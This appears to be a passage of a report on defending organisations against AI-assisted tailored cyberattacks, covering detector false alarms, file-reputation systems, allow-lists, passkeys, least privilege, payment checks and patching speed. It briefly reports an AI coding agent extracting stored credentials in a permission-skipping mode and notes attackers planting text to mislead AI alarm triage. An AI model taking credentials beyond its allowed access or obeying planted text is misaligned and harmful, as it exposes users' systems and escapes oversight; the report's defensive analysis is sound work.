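An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, of which two are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and two true ones, so only one alarm in 500 is real.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
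|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 2 | 66% |

Detecting every malicious event instead of 99% of them would add one true alarm every 50 days. The company would gain far more by reducing false alarms.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a smaller example of 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag at most 0.001% of harmless events if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. He cited research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half its warnings are false, though nobody had tested this in computer security.

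Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would record more harmless events while attacks would not increase as quickly. AI could change that by making attacks more common. If the company in the million-event example faced 100 times as many attacks, about one alarm in six would be real, but the company would also have to deal with the extra attacks.

Legitimate use of AI also triggers alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were security risks. One real risk in about 17 alerts is much better than one in 500, but a risk here could be an employee giving an AI tool too much access rather than an intrusion.

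Defenders can reduce false alarms by looking for several unusual events on the same computer. Suppose the million events come from 1,000 computers, so each has an average of one false alarm a day. If false alarms are independent, only about four computers a day will have five or more. An intruder who takes 20 steps on one computer has a 99% chance of causing at least five alarms, even if the detector has only a 50% chance of noticing each step. Staff could investigate about five computers a day instead of 1,000 alarms.

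A more patient intruder could take four steps a day, which would reduce the daily chance of reaching five alarms to about 14%. In practice, false alarms also come in clusters, because one software update can make hundreds of computers behave unusually at once.

AI could also examine each alarm before a person does, an approach Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend developing and testing. If it dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, staff would see about ten false alarms and two true ones each day. To do this, the AI would need information that the first detector lacked, such as whether the employee had a reason to open those files. An attacker might also mislead the AI by planting text in a file or log.

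Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend decoy systems designed to attract AI agents. Employees have no reason to use a decoy, so almost every visit is suspicious, whatever the visitor's technique. For example, a company could leave a password for a fake server where an intruder would find it. The decoy fails if the attacker recognises it or never looks there, and harmless scanning programs may set it off. The company must also isolate the decoy so that an intruder can't use it to attack real systems.

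### Files that hardly anyone else has

A malicious program made for one target may evade every signature, but its rarity could also expose it. Reputation systems therefore treat files that appear on few computers as suspicious.

Polonium, a system from the security company Symantec described by Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues in *Polonium* (2011), combined a file's rarity with information about the computers where it appeared. Each computer had a reputation score for how safely its owner seemed to use it, and each file had a score for how likely it was to be harmless. Widely used files started with higher scores, and files that experts had already labelled started with scores close to certainty. The system then adjusted each file's score according to the computers that had it, and each computer's score according to its files. It repeated this several times across 48 million computers and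 903 million files.

Among files that appeared on at least four computers, Polonium detected 87% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. For files on two or three computers, it detected only 48% at the same false-alarm rate, which the researchers considered too low to be usable. They proposed rating a new file "unknown" until about five computers had reported it, so a program made for one victim would stay unknown.

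Distrusting every unknown file would not have worked either. About 94% of the 903 million files had appeared on only one computer. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017), a later study of Symantec's data, found that harmless one-off files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. In 2015, 86% of known malware files and 89% of all program files were unique to one computer, so uniqueness alone was almost no evidence that a file was malicious.

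Many ordinary processes create unique files. The largest source in the study was Microsoft's .NET system. It finishes translating a program into machine code on each user's computer, and the result is usually different every time. Some companies put a serial number or licence key inside each customer's copy. Some tools also modify existing programs, for example to make them harder to copy.

Rarity is more informative on an individual computer, because most of the programs people have are popular ones. *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) examined 20.7 million Windows computers, which had an average of 756 program files each. After the first few weeks, each additional computer reported only about 1.6 files that no earlier one had. Symantec counted many kinds of program file that this study left out, and the average in its data was about 18 one-off files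 per computer.

Individual users differ widely from these averages. Li and colleagues found that almost 40% of computers had few or no one-off files, while a small minority had most of the one-off files, often because their owners used programming tools. A company could therefore block unknown programs on a receptionist's computer with little disruption, but the same rule might stop a programmer from working.

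Li and colleagues also built a classifier for one-off files, using features such as a file's size, its layout and the Windows functions it used. The classifier caught 92% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If there were 80 harmless files for each malicious one, slightly under half of the files it flagged would be malicious. It could classify a file that nobody had seen before, but it was trained on earlier malware, so it could catch a new malicious program only if that program resembled older ones in some of these features.

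*Guilt by Association* reports even better results for Aesop, which judges a file by the other files that tend to appear with it. Aesop detected 99.6% of malware and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless files. But Li and colleagues point out that a file must appear on several computers before either Aesop or Polonium can judge it reliably.

All these accuracy figures cover only files that researchers could label. *Exploring the Long Tail*, a study of downloaded software, found that more than 83% of files could not be classified as harmless or malicious even two years later. More than 69% of the computers in the study had downloaded at least one of these unclassified files. A system that performs well on labelled files may do worse on the rest.

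### When legitimate software is unique too

AI could make rarity a less useful warning sign by helping people write software that nobody else has. Suppose a receptionist's computer gains two harmless one-off programs a year. If an attacker adds a malicious one, staff have three files to investigate. If the receptionist starts using AI to write small tools and creates 200 a year, staff have to find the malicious file among 201.

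Some evidence suggests that software with few users is becoming more common. Apple's App Store gained almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, while downloads rose only 2%. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to people with little or no coding experience who use AI tools. Mawson's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (2026) cites a survey in which 90% of professional developers used AI coding agents at least weekly.

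Neither source counts programs that people write for themselves and never publish, though these would affect reputation systems most. An app in a store has a named publisher and has passed some checks, so a defender can judge it by more than its popularity. The share of program files found on only one computer rose from 81% in 2012 to 89% in 2015, before AI coding tools existed. There appear to be no comparable figures for 2026.

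A company could compensate by recording which tool created each program and on whose behalf. It could then trust a script that its approved coding agent wrote for the receptionist and distrust one that arrived by email. An attacker would have to take over the coding agent or persuade the receptionist to request something harmful.

### Allowing only approved programs

Unlike a blocklist, an allow-list permits only programs that somebody has approved. A malicious program made for one target can't run, because nobody has approved it. The defender doesn't have to recognise the attack or decide whether the program looks suspicious.

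Keeping the list complete is difficult. The US standards institute NIST maintained a public library of 21 million hashes of known software, but Jonas and colleagues found that it covered 0.26% of the files in their study. They saw thousands of new files a day and concluded that a complete list was almost impossible.

A company therefore has to approve its own software, and every update changes the hashes. If 1,000 employees each need one new program or update approved every month, and each approval takes 15 minutes, the approvals take 250 hours a month. A cash machine or a server that runs the same few programs all year needs far less of this work.

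Companies can save work by approving everything from a trusted publisher or store, but attackers can then try to get their own programs approved the same way. Microsoft removed four malicious apps from its Windows store in autumn 2026, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Microsoft Removes Four Malicious 2FA and AI Apps From Its Store*. Three claimed to generate sign-in codes and one to enlarge images. An allow-list that trusted the store would have let all four run. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *披着双重身份验证器、AI图像编辑器的外皮，多款恶意应用一度现身微软商店* (2026) adds that all four installers had digital signatures, which helped them avoid some security warnings. After Microsoft removed the first app, the other three appeared in the store, built with different technology.

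Attackers can also misuse programs already on the list. The Notepad++ attackers, for example, loaded malicious code through a genuine Bitdefender program. To stop this, the list also has to cover the code and scripts that approved programs load, which makes it harder to maintain.

### Sign-in that does not depend on judgement

A passkey replaces a password with a secret that the user's device keeps and never sends. When the user signs in, the website sends a random number and the device uses the secret to sign it. The secret works only for the web address where the user created it, so the browser won't use a real bank's passkey on a fake bank site at another address, however convincing the message that led the user there.

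Passkeys protect an account even when nobody recognises the message, the page or the address as malicious. Many older forms of two-step sign-in don't, because a fake site can ask for a one-time code and immediately use it on the real site. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advises organisations to use passkeys wherever they can and some other second step where they cannot, with priority for remote access and accounts with special privileges.

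A tailored attack can still get around the passkey. An attacker who has researched an employee could call the company's help desk, pretend to be them, say they have lost their phone, and ask for a new sign-in method. The website may also accept an old password as a backup. Malware on the employee's computer can steal the token that keeps them signed in, so the attacker doesn't have to sign in.

Staff have to register their devices, replace lost ones and deal with older applications that accept only passwords. The help desk also needs a careful way to identify people who have lost everything they use to sign in, such as asking a manager to confirm their identity in person. If that procedure is weak, an attacker can impersonate an employee to the help desk instead of attacking the passkey.

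### Limiting access and outgoing connections

Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs. This limits what an intruder can reach, though it doesn't keep them out. If each of 50 departments can open only its own files, a stolen password from one department exposes about 2% of the files instead of all of them.

Withholding administrator rights from employees can stop a later step in an attack, as in the case of the malicious store apps. If a computer had only Windows' built-in antivirus, the malware asked the user for administrator rights and then exempted the main drive from scanning. An employee without those rights could not have granted them. The malware would still have run, but with fewer privileges and with the antivirus still scanning the main drive.

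Attackers who research a company can look for people whose accounts have wide access. They can also use a software flaw to gain extra privileges, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did on Linux in tests. Restricting access takes continuous work, because people change jobs and need temporary access, which administrators often forget to remove. AI agents add to the problem because they may act with all their user's rights. In one case Sophos observed, Claude Code extracted stored credentials while running in a mode that skips permission requests. Sophos recommends disabling that mode centrally.

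A company can also allow its computers to contact only approved outside addresses. Unlike a blocklist, which stops only the servers already on it, this blocks even a server the attacker set up an hour ago for this victim alone. The restriction makes it harder for an intruder to send commands to malware or take data out.

This control works best on servers that communicate with a few known systems. Office staff need so much of the web that a short list would stop them from working. Even on servers, somebody has to update the list when a supplier changes its address.

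An attacker can get around limits on where a machine may send data by using a permitted service, such as the company's own cloud storage provider, or by finding a machine with fewer restrictions. At the internet provider that Microsoft described, such limits delayed the attackers by only minutes because they did not cover every server. They might have stopped the attack if the unrestricted server had refused connections from neighbouring machines.

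### Confirming payments

A tailored message can ask for money without involving malware, a fake website or a stolen password. The recipient can defeat it by confirming the request through another channel. If a supplier's email gives new bank details, the finance department calls the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, because the number in the email may be the attacker's.

The check works whether a criminal sends the same invoice to a million companies or spends a week researching one. It also works when the attacker has broken into the supplier's real email account and a filter may find nothing unusual about the sender. To succeed, the attacker would still have to control the phone number, change the company's records beforehand, or persuade an employee to skip the call. An employee may skip it if an urgent request appears to come from the chief executive, so the rule must apply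 to executives' requests too.

A company can limit the cost of checking payments by calling to confirm only new payees and changes of bank details. If it has 500 of these a year, each check takes ten minutes and staff time costs $50 an hour, the checks cost about $4,200 a year. That is worth paying if it prevents one $50,000 fraud every ten years. The checks would not help someone who means to pay a shop without realising it is fake, because the call would confirm that the shop wants the money.

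### One patch for many attacks

A patch is a shared defence that works well even when attackers vary their code. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a customer's name but doesn't check the length. An attacker can exploit this with many different messages, and AI can write a new one for each target. But every message must contain a name longer than 100 bytes, so a patch from the supplier that checks the length blocks them all.

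Before the patch is ready, a filter in front of the program can do the same job by rejecting any message whose name is too long. Like the filters in *Vigilante*, it is based on the flaw itself rather than on one particular attack, as an ordinary signature would be. The filter has to parse the program's messages well enough to find the name, even when they are encrypted or compressed. If it misreads a message, it may let an attack through or reject a customer with a long name.

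Defenders can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it if a researcher or an AI model finds it first. Every customer who installs the patch is then safe from that flaw. This defence still depends on the flaw being repeated, because one patch protects many customers only if they all run the same software.

AI has increased the supply of patches. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne, who said major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. By early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

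The number of fixes doesn't show how much harder software has become to attack, because that depends on whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose a product has 100 exploitable flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 20 of them at random. On average, four will be the same, which leaves attackers with 16. If each side finds 90, attackers are left with nine. If both sides use similar models that tend to find the same flaws, the overlap is larger, which in this case helps defenders, although an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

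### Attackers who are faster than the fix

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. AI can speed up this work. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm, for instance, read newly published advisories and used them to break into machines.

If the same proportion of the remaining unpatched organisations install a patch each hour, the share still exposed when attackers have a working exploit is e^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is the time attackers need and *T* is the average time organisations take to patch.

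| Average time to patch | Exploit ready after 10 days | After 1 day | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% exposed | 97% | 99% |
| 3 days | 4% | 72% | 92% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 2% | 37% |

If organisations take, as an illustration, an average of three days to install a patch, nearly all of them are protected from attackers who need ten days to exploit the flaw, but few are protected from attackers who need one. The 2026 reports of record numbers of patches do not show how quickly organisations installed them.

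Official advice on patching has become more demanding. In CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (2026), FBI official Colleen Ferranti argues that organisations can no longer patch once a quarter and should patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks. With quarterly patching, a flaw that becomes public at a random time stays open for about 45 days on average. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now asks for patches "within hours (rather than days)" for systems that remain on the internet. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the simulated Zero Energy network took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so even a same-day patch could come too late.

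Installing every patch immediately has risks, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed. A hospital may need to test a patch before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, while an attacker who crashes a target by mistake can try another. This difference helps explain a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon, reported by Martin in September, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. While it tests the patch, the hospital can reduce its exposure with a filter or a temporary disconnection.

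The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach similar hacking abilities during 2027. Until then, providers of the leading models can try to block some misuse. The agency therefore wants organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

### Flaws that only one target has

A patch for one program doesn't help a company whose own software has a different flaw. Custom-built applications already had this problem, and AI coding tools could make it much more common. Mawson reports that nine in ten AI-generated open-source applications, in a sample of more than 9,000, had at least one security flaw. That figure includes flaws of any severity, some of which an attacker may be unable to exploit.

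Each of these applications needs its own search and its own fix. A large supplier can spread the cost of a $20,000 search over a million customers, at two cents each, but a company that had an AI agent write its booking system has nobody to share the cost with. The company could have another agent check the code much more cheaply, although that agent may overlook the same mistakes. If one victim reports an attack on its booking system, others can learn what kind of mistake to look for, but they still have to find it in their own code.

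A company can protect software with unknown flaws by making it harder to reach. The NCSC suggests moving many internet-facing systems behind a sign-in service or a private network, so that an attacker has to get through that barrier before testing the application. This works for a booking system that only staff use. If customers need to use it, the company has to leave at least some of it open to strangers, and the safety of the open part then depends on how well the company has checked the code.
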